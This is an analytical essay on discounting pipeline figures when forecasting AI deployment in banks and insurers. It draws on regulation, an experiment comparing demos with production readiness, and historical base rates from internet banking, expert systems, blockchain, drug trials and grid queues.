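Banks generally validate a model after paying to develop it but before first using it, so a bank can reject a model that its developers consider finished. A bank with an urgent need may put a model into production before it has passed validation, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

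The guidance is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, withdrew a separate document on credit scoring that had been in effect since 1997.

The biggest gap for forecasters is that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to include, and leave each bank to choose its own controls. One executive told Deloitte that 80–90% of new use cases are generative. If that is even roughly right, the best-defined approval step in US banking does not apply to most new projects. The OCC said the regulators planned to request information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds.

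The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For these two uses, the company itself must also assess before launch whether the system meets the requirements. Some of this work has to start early, because a lender would struggle to document its choice of training data after the team that chose it had moved on.

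These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that the delay does not materially reduce the work and that many of the technical standards are still in development.

The EU AI Act's duties for credit models are now due to begin in December 2027, which falls within any two-year forecast made today. The Act mostly exempts systems already in service by then, unless their design later changes significantly, so lenders have a reason to launch credit models before that date. If many do, a forecaster who extrapolates from 2027 launches will expect too many in 2028.

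In the United States, each state regulates the insurance sold there. A motor insurer with a new pricing model usually has to file its rates with the state's insurance department, which checks that they are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In some states the insurer must wait for approval. In others it can charge the new rates as soon as it has filed them, or charge them first and file within a set period. An insurer could be using a model in Illinois while waiting for permission in California, and a survey with a single "in production" category would not show the difference.

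Rate filing is the only one of these steps in which a public authority may decide on a system before launch. Banks validate their own models, and developers of EU credit and insurance systems do their own assessments. The speed of approval therefore depends largely on how many validators a firm employs and how cautious they are, and no public source records either. Large banks commonly keep inventories of their models, including those under development, so many have the data that forecasters lack.

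None of the three steps would apply to the motor insurer's claims tool, because the insurer is not a bank, the Act's insurance category covers only life and health, and the tool does not set prices. The tool would still have to comply with data protection law and pass the insurer's own reviews, but two tools at the same pilot stage in the same company can face very different obstacles.

### When nobody has set the standard

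Some projects stall after a successful test because nobody has decided how well they need to perform. In 2025 the FCA asked for views on AI Live Testing, a scheme in which it helps firms try out AI in real conditions. According to its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents described "Proof of Concept (PoC) paralysis", and many firms reported that their proofs of concept worked technically but went no further because of concerns such as regulatory uncertainty and skills shortages.

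Respondents asked, for example, whether 90% accuracy was enough or a tool needed 95%, and whether it had to match human staff or beat them. Some said that without clear direction, firms err on the side of caution or leave the decision to internal committees, which can focus too much on worst cases. UK rules also make senior managers personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps", and a few respondents thought managers who were unsure what this meant might hesitate to proceed.

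This evidence has an obvious bias. Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms. The others included consultancies, AI companies and trade associations, many of which would benefit from clearer rules or more help from the regulator. The respondents were also commenting on a proposal for that kind of help. Still, their account explains how a rule can stop a project at a late stage without anyone formally rejecting it.

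The scheme itself may provide better evidence. QA Financial (2026) reports that the latest group of firms started testing in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year, and that an evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA planned for only about five to ten firms in each group, so the evaluation will probably be more useful for learning why projects stall than for estimating how often they do.

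### An experiment on demonstrations and production

A controlled experiment can show how many AI tools look finished without being ready. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran one on six kinds of document work that financial firms do every day:

- extracting fixed details from fund documents
- screening names against a reference list
- checking whether a closing balance matches a list of transactions
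- classifying clients under EU investment rules
- summarising a filing with references to the source
- comparing fees and withdrawal terms across four filings

Ahuja, an independent researcher, gave each task to four AI models, with the tool built in three ways. The first version only did the task. The second also had to cite its sources, state its confidence in each answer and decline to answer when the document did not support an answer. The third did all this, then checked and corrected its own work. Ahuja ran each of the resulting 72 configurations three times.

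A configuration passed the demonstration if it got everything right in one run on one case, which is roughly what a steering committee sees. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed, but only 32 of those passed the four-part production test.

| Production test | What a configuration had to achieve | Failures among the 25 | Failed this test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% of answers correct across all cases and runs | 22 | 2 |
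| Repeatability | The same output every time from the same input | 8 | 3 |
| Traceable sources | At least 95% of cited passages actually in the document | 6 | 0 |
| Useful confidence | More confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, in at least 70% of comparisons | 15 | 0 |

Twenty of the 25 configurations failed more than one test. Accuracy was by far the most common problem, but three configurations had no accuracy problem and failed only because their output changed between runs, which a single demonstration cannot reveal.

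Every configuration extracted the fixed details perfectly, but accuracy on matching balances to transactions averaged 80%. One of the four models scored only 32% on that task, although it averaged 93% across all six tasks. It did no better than chance at judging whether the balance matched, and it got the size of the discrepancy right far less often. A committee that saw only one case the model happened to get right could easily have approved it.

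No configuration was production-ready on the two tasks that used real filings, the summaries and the comparisons. All 32 successes were among the 48 configurations that worked on documents Ahuja had generated with a script. Ahuja did this to be certain of the correct answers, but points out that the generated documents are cleaner than real ones, so the gap in practice is probably wider.

Ahuja also measured how much of the output a person would still have to check to keep errors below 1%. With the plain tools, it was all of it, because their output didn't show which answers were doubtful. Adding sources and stated confidence cut this to 49%. Self-checking cut it to 44% but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. On cases held back for testing, errors stayed below the limit in 17 of 20 configurations with sources and stated confidence, and in 16 of 20 with self-checking. Ahuja treats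 the self-checking version as the only one that broke the limit, which makes too much of a difference of one configuration.

### How far the 56% applies to real projects

Of the configurations that passed the demonstration, 56% were fit for production, but there are several reasons not to use this figure as a conversion rate for pilots in regulated firms.

Ahuja acknowledges that the thresholds rest on one practitioner's judgement, and published them so that others could dispute them. No regulator requires 99% accuracy for these tasks, and the FCA's respondents could not say whether 90% or 95% was enough. Tools for screening names were right 98.3% of the time on average, so more of them might have passed at a threshold of 98%, but a lower threshold could also lead a bank to miss sanctioned customers.

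Ahuja also notes that the experiment was small, with six tasks, four models and three runs, and that three ways of building a tool can't represent everything firms deploy. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third got a perfect score by making the same mistake. Ahuja noticed the implausible result and corrected the key, but similar errors could remain in answers that depend on legal judgement. The tests also left out things a regulated firm would need, such as a record of human sign-off and stable behaviour when the supplier updates the model.

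The demonstration is also a much easier test than a pilot. The motor insurer's handlers would see the claims tool's proposals for three months, and they would notice long before the end if the tool was often wrong. Since 22 of the 25 failures involved accuracy, a longer trial would probably have caught most of them. The 56% is better read as a warning about projects that managers approve after a quick proof of concept.

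Firms can also switch to another tool if one fails. The 32 successes must have come from at least three of the six tasks, because each task had only 12 configurations. A bank that tried all 12 for each task could therefore have automated at least half of the tasks, even if its first choice of model failed on every task.

The experiment does support one side of the argument about timing, because none of these tests has to wait until the end of a project. Ahuja points out that running the same input three times and checking that the cited passages exist costs almost nothing. A firm that did both during its proof of concept would have fewer pilots but could trust them more. A firm that left these checks to its validators would have more pilots and more late failures. Two banks under the same rules could therefore have very different conversion rates.

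### Systems abandoned after launch

If approvals worked well, firms would abandon most bad projects before launch. Chappidi and Singh (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *To Build or Not to Build*. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for systems that organisations had stopped building or using. After they removed cases that did not involve AI, or in which the system had only been changed or had returned, 91 cases from 2016 to 2025 remained. Organisations had abandoned 77 of these (85%) after deployment, 5% at the pilot stage and another 5% at the proposal stage.

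The 85% figure reflects how systems get into the database. Volunteers compile it from public reports of harm and controversy, so it leaves out a claims tool that an insurer drops after a proof of concept, before the tool can harm customers or attract press coverage. Chappidi and Singh explain this and do not present the figure as a rate for AI projects in general.

If the press covers withdrawals much more often than early cancellations, the database can show mostly late cancellations even when most happened early. Suppose firms cancel 1,000 projects before launch and withdraw 200 afterwards. If the press covers 1% of the first group and 30% of the second, the database will contain 10 early cancellations and 60 late ones. Late cancellations will make up 86% of the database, although only 17% of the abandoned projects had launched.

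In records that include unlaunched projects, by contrast, most of the projects that ended did so before deployment. In the matched federal inventory, agencies retired 157 uses from the pipeline in a year and 80 that were already deployed, so the pipeline accounted for about two-thirds of retirements. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems. Only one was abandoned at the deployment stage, and the others stopped at points such as data collection or model evaluation.

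The reasons for stopping also differed. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about 40% of the incident cases. Among the practitioners' 17 examples, which included five systems they thought their employers should have dropped, such concerns came up once, while technical and data problems came up 14 times. The sample was small and came from many industries, so this is weak evidence that regulation stops few projects before launch. Regulation's role may also be undercounted, because a project can run out of money while it waits for approval and its team may then blame the budget.

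The incident cases still show that approval does not guarantee a model will stay in use for long. Under the US guidance, a bank keeps monitoring a model after launch and may have to adjust or rebuild it if its performance drops. Not every company has staff for this. In *Why insurance AI pilots stall after deployment* (Green, 2026), Rob Galbraith, chief executive of Forestview Insights, describes how insurers close a project once the model is live and move the data scientists elsewhere, leaving nobody to monitor or upgrade it.

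### Low stakes and little autonomy

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, financial firms rated 62% of their current AI use cases as low in materiality, meaning they mattered little to customers, decisions or finances, and 16% as high. Of all use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

Approval rules encourage this pattern. Under the US guidance, a bank may only need to list a model it judges immaterial and watch whether the model becomes more important, while a highly material model calls for much more rigorous oversight. Low-stakes projects therefore face fewer requirements and should reach production sooner.

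If few high-stakes projects are in use, approvals may be holding them back, or firms may be proposing fewer of them, since a bank has hundreds of routine tasks and only a few decisions that could seriously damage it. To tell which, a forecaster would need to know the materiality of projects in the pipeline as well as of those in use.

Using a single conversion rate for a whole pipeline can be badly misleading. Suppose a pipeline of 50 projects has the same mix as the 2024 survey, with 31 low-, 11 medium- and 8 high-materiality projects. Suppose also that 50% of the low-materiality projects, 30% of the medium and 10% of the high go live within two years. About 20 projects would be deployed, an overall rate of 39%. Applying that rate to the eight high-materiality projects would predict about three deployments, but the hypothetical 10% rate implies fewer than one.

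The same problem is more acute with AI agents. According to DIGIT, the 105 firms that completed the full UK survey in 2026 described what their agents were allowed to do.

| What firms use agents for | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone except where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

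The 2% for 2026 is a share of firms, about two of the 105, while the 2% for 2024 is a share of use cases across all kinds of AI, so comparing them can't show whether autonomy has grown.

Firms' plans suggest they will stay cautious where money is at stake. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for any one sensitive activity, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Better models may change these policies, but a trading firm can still bar a very capable agent from trading.

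A forecast therefore has to specify what kind of deployment counts. "Most UK financial firms will have deployed AI agents by the end of 2028" was already true of the survey's respondents in October 2026 if decision support counts. If the agents must act with little human involvement, the share of firms that have deployed them would have to rise more than 25-fold in just over two years.

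## What earlier technology pipelines in banking and insurance predicted

It is too early to know how firms' plans for AI agents will turn out, but banks and insurers have made similar plans for other technologies, and three of those episodes are old enough to judge: rule-based AI in the 1980s, internet banking around 2000 and blockchain after 2016. In each case, someone published a figure for what firms were developing or planning, and others recorded at least part of what followed. Three well-documented cases can't provide a general success rate for new technology, but they can help explain why some plans come true and others don't.

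### Internet banking

In the late 1990s American banks began letting customers check balances, move money and pay bills online. Banks did not have to report whether they offered this, so in August and September 1999 the OCC asked its examiners to fill in a questionnaire about every national bank, including the bank's plans up to the end of 2000. *Internet Banking* (Furst, Lang and Nolle, 2000) reported that 464 banks, or 19.9%, already offered the service. If every bank carried out its plans, 1,046 banks, or 44.9%, would offer it by the end of 2000.

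| Bank's assets | Offering internet banking, third quarter of 1999 | Expected by end of 2000 if all plans came true |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 7.1% | 25.3% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 27.1% | 61.1% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| $10 billion and over | 100% | 100% |
| All national banks | 19.9% | 44.9% |

This pipeline figure is better than almost any available for AI because it covered all the banks, not only those that volunteered, and the examiners had no product to sell.

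In the next count, published in a paper also called *Internet Banking*, Carlson, Furst and colleagues (2001) found that 37% of national banks offered the service in the last quarter of 2000. The plans had implied a rise of 25 percentage points and the actual rise was about 17, so roughly two-thirds of the planned growth happened on time. The share of planning banks that followed through may have been a little lower, because some banks that began offering the service may have had no plans to in 1999. That share could also be off by a few points if the two counts treated credit card banks differently.

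Most of the missing third of planned launches seem to have been delayed rather than cancelled. In 1999, 46.2% of banks had no plans to go online, and about 9% presumably meant to start after 2000. If the banks that missed the deadline (8 points) still intended to launch, about 17% of banks should have had outstanding plans at the end of 2000, and Carlson and colleagues recorded 18%. The share without plans was 45%, almost the same as in 1999. These are totals, so some banks may have given up while others made new plans, but if many had cancelled, about as many others would have had to make new plans to keep the totals this steady.

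A forecaster in 1999 could also have ignored the plans and extended the trend. The OCC's figure was 6% in the second quarter of 1998, five quarters before the 1999 count, and the end of 2000 was five quarters after it. The forecast depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends.

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2000 | Error against the actual 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points again | 34% | −3 |
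| Assume all plans come true | 45% | +8 |
| Continue along an S-shaped curve | 49% | +12 |
| Repeat the same growth rate | 66% | +29 |

Economists have good reasons to prefer an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. Sullivan and Wang (2017), in *Internet Banking*, derived it from a model in which banks differ in size because their costs differ. On the standard version of the curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a constant factor over equal periods. That ratio rose from 0.064 to 0.248 in the first five quarters, a factor of 3.9. Growth by the same factor over the next five quarters would give a ratio of 0.97, or adoption by 49% of banks.

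The straight-line projection came closest, but a forecaster in 1999 would have had no particular reason to choose it, because adoption was visibly speeding up. The plans were more accurate than the two methods that allowed for acceleration.

Plans worked fairly well here partly because each bank had essentially one project. If that project failed in 1999, the bank had no internet banking, whereas a bank with nine AI projects counts as a user if one succeeds. The two-thirds figure is therefore close to a conversion rate for projects, and far above the 18% of pipeline uses that US federal agencies deployed in a year. The projects were also easier because banks could use outside suppliers and did not have to wait for competitors. Carlson and colleagues pointed out that many small and medium-sized banks relied on such suppliers because they could not have built the service alone.

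Weak customer demand did not stop banks from offering internet banking. Banks with internet banking already held 84% of small deposit accounts in 1999, but few customers used it. Furst and colleagues attributed this to a lack of demand for the services offered, and cited research showing that many customers who signed up later stopped using them. Carlson and colleagues compared banking with online share trading, which could cut the cost of a trade from nearly $100 to perhaps $10. Moving a current account online saved customers much less.

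Banks launched internet banking anyway, because by then many saw it as a competitive necessity. Carlson and colleagues looked for an effect on national banks' return on equity in 1999, allowing for factors such as size, age and loan quality, and found none. Judged by the test MIT's researchers applied to generative AI, internet banking would have looked like a failure during one of the fastest rollouts in American banking.

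Banks were less successful with their plans for more advanced services. They planned to increase the number offering online cash management, which helps businesses handle payments and balances, by more than 500% by the end of 2000. Since the number of banks online was due to rise by about 125%, the share of online banks offering cash management would have had to rise at least 2.7-fold. By mid-2000, that share had roughly doubled among banks with over $1 billion in assets, but among the smallest online banks it was still 14%, the same as in 1999. Small banks could buy a basic website more easily than they could win business customers for a complicated product.

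The plans were least useful for long-run forecasts. They led to a forecast that was too high over 15 months, but over 15 years they would have led to one that was far too low. Almost half of national banks had no plans to go online in 1999, and the same was true at the end of 2000. A forecaster who took those answers as permanent would have expected a large group of banks to stay offline. Carlson and colleagues doubted that this would happen if customer demand grew, and they were right, as American banks without online access are now rare.

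### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. A life insurer's system might require a medical report for any applicant over 50 with high blood pressure. These programs were among the first kinds of AI that companies sold, and large financial firms adopted them early.

In 1987 the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand surveyed 90 of the largest US financial institutions. O'Leary and Watkins report in *Prior Surveys on Expert Systems in Accounting, Auditing and Related Areas* that 12% of the firms were using expert systems, 31% were developing them and 10% were planning them. So more than three-quarters of the firms with any involvement (41 of 53 percentage points) had no expert system in use. Among insurers, just over 40% were at least researching the technology.

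Enthusiasm for expert systems resembled that in recent AI surveys. Of the firms developing an expert system, 93% believed the technology was a competitive necessity, although 57% had seen no benefits yet. But 53% of participants thought it was too early for their companies to assess whether they needed it. Respondents said the development that would matter most was a track record of success in their industry.

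Expectations were still high in Britain a few years later. Wright and Rowe's *Expert Systems in the UK Life Insurance Industry* (1993) found that about 90% of the life insurers that answered its survey were active in expert systems. Of these respondents, 59% expected to have systems in operation within three years.

Checking those plans properly would require a later count of the same firms, but the best follow-up tracked systems rather than firms. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, took a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987 and telephoned companies to find out what had become of them. By 1992, most of the systems Gill traced had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

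If a third of systems last five years, firms lose about 20% of them a year. US federal agencies retired about 14% of their deployed AI uses in one year, and at that rate 47% would last five years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since an old system can keep running without "thriving", but they are close enough to suggest that heavy losses after launch are normal. These losses matter a great deal for long forecasts. If half of a pipeline of 50 projects reached production and a third of those were still running five years later, about eight would be left.

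Gill attributed the failures mainly to users who did not accept the system, developers who left, a difficult handover from development to maintenance, and changes in the organisation's priorities. The systems had not generally failed on technical performance or economic objectives. Suppose two programmers build the motor insurer a system with 2,000 rules for assessing repair costs. It works well, but then both programmers leave and car makers start fitting cameras in bumpers, which makes a minor bump much more expensive to repair. Nobody knows which rules to change, a problem that better software in 1990 would not have prevented, and the handlers go back to their own judgement.

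*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, a review of published articles, gives a more favourable picture, identifying 440 systems in use. This is compatible with Gill's result, because companies rarely publish articles about systems they have dropped, and a system described as operational in 1988 stays in the count after its owner switches it off. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports a separate survey of UK organisations, which found very little use, often in routine roles. Gill also mentions a predicted $4 billion market that turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

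Insurers kept automating underwriting, the decision on whom to insure and at what price, which was one of the tasks for which they had wanted expert systems. Rowe and Wright (1993), in *Expert Systems in Insurance*, judged that underwriting was a favoured use of these systems and that life insurance had made the most progress. For *Automated Life Underwriting* (2009), the Society of Actuaries commissioned a survey of how life insurers used automated underwriting systems, which by then had existed for some time. Someone who tracked only the label "expert system" would have seen a technology fade away and missed the continued automation of underwriting. Forecasts that track the term "AI agents" could go wrong in the same way if vendors drop it.

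### Blockchain

A blockchain, or shared ledger, is a database that several organisations update together under agreed rules, so none of them has to own the master copy. Banks hoped to use it to settle payments and trades without spending days reconciling their records.

In 2016 the Economist Intelligence Unit surveyed 200 banks in 16 countries for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Leading the pack in blockchain banking*. Asked when they expected to have blockchains in commercial production and at scale, 15% of the banks said 2017, 51% said 2018 and 34% said 2020. These figures add up to 100%, so either every bank surveyed expected to succeed within about four years or IBM's chart left out the ones that didn't. At the time, only a handful of banks were using blockchains commercially.

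In the same survey, more than half of the banks named regulatory constraints among their top three barriers, more than half named immature technology, and about half named the lack of a clear return on investment. A bank that can't see how a project will make money and thinks the technology isn't ready has a weak basis for expecting to run it at scale in two years. IBM, which sold blockchain services, nevertheless concluded that adoption was accelerating. Reuters reported this under the headline *Banks adopting blockchain 'dramatically faster' than expected*, although the survey had mostly measured intentions.

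The record of the largest joint projects is poor. In 2016 five insurers and reinsurers, Aegon, Allianz, Munich Re, Swiss Re and Zurich, founded B3i to test blockchain in their industry, and ten more joined in 2017, according to Atlas Magazine's *Blockchain* (2022). Ledger Insights' *Major insurers pull the plug on B3i insurance blockchain consortium* reports that B3i became a company in 2018, raised more than $20 million in its first large funding round and eventually had over twenty backers, all insurance firms. It released its first product, for reinsurance against property catastrophes, in July 2019.

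B3i reached live use, and Allianz and Swiss Re used its technology to place a reinsurance contract as late as April 2022 (Sheehan, 2022, *B3i fails to raise new capital, enters insolvency*). Three months later the company filed for insolvency because its shareholders would not put in more money. John Dacey, Swiss Re's chief financial officer, praised the quality of the work but told Insurance Journal (2022) that "we did not see the volumes in the demand". We.trade, a trade-finance network that European banks had set up, closed the same year.

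B3i was a single blockchain project shared by insurers, but a survey of insurers' pipelines in 2018 would have counted it once for each member that reported it. If all 15 early members had done so, the survey would have shown 15 projects, and a forecaster might have expected a few to fail and the rest to survive. Instead, all 15 would have ended together when B3i ran out of money.

The Australian stock exchange, ASX, planned to replace CHESS, its system for clearing and settling Australian share trades, with one built on a shared ledger. In 2022, after several delays, it hired the consultancy Accenture to review the project. ASX had indicated that the new system was nearly ready, but Accenture found it no more than 63% complete, according to Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*. That November, ASX (2022) announced that it would reassess the whole project and write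 off A$245–255 million of software.

Finextra reported that trading firms had spent an estimated A$100 million of their own money preparing for ASX's new system. Many of them could have listed that work as a project close to deployment, and a forecaster reading their records would not have learned that it depended on software that was only about three-fifths finished. ASX settled on a new design in November 2023, a year after it halted the project.

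Euromoney points out that Deutsche Börse and the Swiss exchange group SIX both have working blockchain systems, though ASX was attempting something more complex than either. These successes still fall far short of the plans banks gave IBM, under which all 200 would have been using blockchain commercially by 2020.

### Why the three turned out differently

| | Internet banking | Expert systems | Blockchain |
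|---|---|---|---|
| Plans at the time | 45% of US national banks by the end of 2000 | 41% of large US financial firms developing or planning in 1987, with none in use | 100% of 200 banks in production at scale by 2020 |
| What happened | 37% by the end of 2000 | About a third of traced systems thriving after five years | B3i insolvent and ASX's project halted in 2022 |
| Demand from users | Weak at first | Many users did not accept the systems | Too little business on B3i |
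| Rivals or partners needed | No | No | Yes |
| Upkeep after launch | Often by outside suppliers | Often depended on a few developers | Depended on continued joint funding |

All three technologies faced weak demand, so that alone does not explain why one succeeded and the others failed. Weak demand did more damage where a little-used service was expensive to keep running. A bank could cheaply maintain an unpopular website until customers started using it, but B3i needed its shareholders to fund a whole company.

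The need for partners is a clearer dividing line. A firm becomes more likely to use AI with every project it adds, but each partner that a shared network can't do without lowers the network's chance of working. If 15 partners each have a 90% chance of joining and staying, and the network needs all of them, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. This understates the chances of B3i, which could have survived losing a few members, but it's a reasonable model of an exchange that can't switch systems until its main brokers can connect.

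Most AI projects in finance resemble internet banking in that one firm can deploy them without its rivals. A motor insurer, for example, can start using a claims tool whatever other insurers do. A few projects need rivals to take part, such as a fraud model that several banks train on their pooled transactions. A forecaster should count such a model as one project with a doubtful future, however many banks list it.

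AI has more in common with expert systems in the upkeep it needs. A deployed model needs people to maintain it, which insurers don't always provide. Buying a model from a supplier solves part of this problem because the supplier keeps improving it, but an insurer may need to retest its claims tool each time the underlying model changes. If Gill's survival rate applies to AI at all, it probably applies best to custom tools that one small team built and understands.

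### Whether old base rates fit AI

None of the earlier technologies improved as quickly as AI does now. A team whose claims tool misreads invoices today can reasonably expect a much more capable version within six months, which a team abandoning an expert system in 1990 could not. Past conversion rates could therefore be too low for AI.

The best recent evidence for that worry comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, whose *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that nearly all were too low. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of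 very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

The mathematics result has little bearing on how many claims tools insurers will deploy. The revenue is more relevant, because customers don't usually keep paying for something they don't use. But revenue growth doesn't mean that pipeline projects convert faster than the old rates imply. Revenue can also grow because firms start new projects, use existing tools more heavily or switch on features that were never in a pipeline. Forecasters can be too pessimistic about total use while managers are too optimistic about their own pilots, as Deloitte's respondents were.

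Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue instead, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), that human and organisational change will do more than AI's capabilities to set the pace of its effects, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. Gill's study provides a good historical precedent for their view. Expert systems mostly fell out of use because of staffing, handovers and priorities, rather than wrong answers, which faster technical progress might have fixed.

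How much better models help depends on why projects fail. Suppose 25 of 50 pilots would fail with today's models, 10 because the model makes too many mistakes and 15 because of old core systems, unclear responsibility or a lack of interest among staff. If better models fix half of the first group, 30 pilots reach production instead of 25. Even a perfect model could raise the total only to 35 if the other 15 pilots still fail. Applied to a pipeline, Todd's dispute with Kapoor and colleagues is largely about the size of those two groups and whether the second can shrink too.

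AI can probably make its own deployment easier, to some extent. Connecting a model to an old claims system is mostly software work, and coding is the task at which AI has advanced furthest in practice. If a coding agent cuts the cost of that connection by three-quarters, some projects that were technically sound but too expensive become worth finishing. AI can help much less with deciding which manager answers for a wrongly refused claim, or with persuading handlers to trust a tool they never asked for. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A bank can check whether a closing balance matches a list of transactions, but it may take years to find out whether a lending decision was good.

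Fast improvement in AI models can also slow a pipeline down. A manager who expects a much better model next spring has a good reason to extend this year's pilot, and a survey will then show the project still in pilot. Progress can shorten the life of deployed tools too, because a bank may replace a working system after 18 months with a better one. A register would list this as a retirement and a new deployment, and readers could mistake the retirement for a failure, which is what the retirement of an expert system usually was.

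Current evidence partly supports each side. In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose sharply in a year, which is difficult to explain without better models, while the share of smaller ones did not change. Both groups could buy much the same models, so the gap must come mostly from other things, such as money, staff, data and the kinds of work they do. Conversion rates from even two years ago are therefore probably too low for a large bank's pipeline, but may still be about right for a small insurer's.

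## How to discount a pipeline figure

Discounting a pipeline means multiplying the number of projects at each stage by the share of comparable projects that went into use, and allowing for the time they took. Drug development and electricity supply both have records long enough to provide such figures.

### Drug trials

Before a regulator decides on a new drug, the company developing it tests it on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, Phase 2 checks whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 tests it on more patients and against other treatments. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced 41,040 company-sponsored programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease, through records from 2000 to October 2015.

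| Phase reached | Chance of eventual approval | Median length of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 13.8% | 1.6 years |
| Phase 2 | About 21% | 2.9 years |
| Phase 3 | 59.0% | 3.8 years |

The paper's Phase 2 total of 35.1% cannot be the average. It is identical to the figure for infectious disease. Only vaccines had a higher rate, and cancer, by far the largest group, had a rate of 6.7%. Weighting the nine disease groups by their number of programmes gives an average of 21%.

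A pipeline of 100 drugs would therefore produce about 14 approvals if all were in Phase 1 and 59 if all were in Phase 3. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* applies approval rates of 10.8%, 16.0% and 44.1% to Phases 1, 2 and 3. At those rates, 30 therapies, ten in each phase, would produce about seven approvals. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* also accounts for delay by estimating a year of approval, as well as a chance of success, for each late-stage trial.

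The counting method can matter as much as the data. Some trials are missing from the databases, so Wong and colleagues inferred them, assuming, for example, that a drug with Phase 1 and Phase 3 records had passed Phase 2. The older method uses only the recorded steps between phases and multiplies their success rates. On the same data, it gives a 6.9% success rate from Phase 1 to approval, half the rate Wong and colleagues found.

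The researchers also counted a programme as terminated if no further step followed within 360 days after Phase 1, 540 days after Phase 2 or 900 days after Phase 3. An AI register could do the same with pilots that have not changed stage for, say, 18 months, since managers rarely announce that a pilot has ended.

Newer estimates differ by a similar factor. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found an average success rate of 14.3% across 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, ranging from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. That is an average of company rates, but dividing all 274 approvals by all 2,092 active ingredients gives 13.1%. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the figure for 2014–2023 at 6.7%. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports rates by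 disease area from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood diseases.

Forecasters should estimate delays separately from success rates. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reported that success rates in drug development were holding steady while development times had lengthened to match the longest of the past decade. A forecaster who had the success rate right would still have expected the drugs too early.

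### Power projects waiting for the grid

Developers who want to connect a large power station or battery to the US transmission grid must apply to the grid operator. The operator studies what new equipment the connection needs and how much the developer must pay. The list of applicants is called the interconnection queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects data on these queues from across the country every year.

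*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19% of the power projects that applied to connect to the US grid between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024. Developers had withdrawn 72%, and most of the rest were still waiting. Larger projects were less likely to be operating, so only 13% of the proposed capacity was. The share of projects operating was 30% for gas, 20% for wind, 13% for solar and 8% for batteries.

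Even a signed connection agreement, often the last step before construction, does not guarantee that a plant will be built. Of the agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 49% had led to a working plant by the end of 2024 and 36% had ended in withdrawal. An AI project that has passed its pilot and has a budget is in a similar position.

The queue also shows that taking developers' dates literally can produce a forecast that is far too high. At the end of 2024 it held 2,290 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and developers had proposed to start 1,400 GW of it before 2028, or roughly 470 GW a year. Discounting the total to 13 per cent leaves about 300 GW. Projects now take more than five years from request to operation, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's July 2026 update, and 300 GW spread over five years is about 60 GW a year. In 2025, 50 GW started operating,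 according to *2024 to 2025 queue changes*, a report from Interconnection.fyi, the company that supplies the laboratory's data.

The close match is partly luck, because today's queue has a different mix of technologies from the one used to calculate the 13%, and many of today's projects have already waited for years. But an error of 10 GW is much smaller than one of 420 GW.

Canary Media, a clean energy news site, gave the completion rate as 14% for capacity requested between 2000 and 2018, and the next two updates each gave 13%. These figures mostly cover the same projects, though, since each update adds one year of requests to a long list of old ones. Meanwhile, the typical time from request to operation rose from 22 months for projects finished in 2008 to 55 months for those finished in 2024.

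### Why AI has no such record

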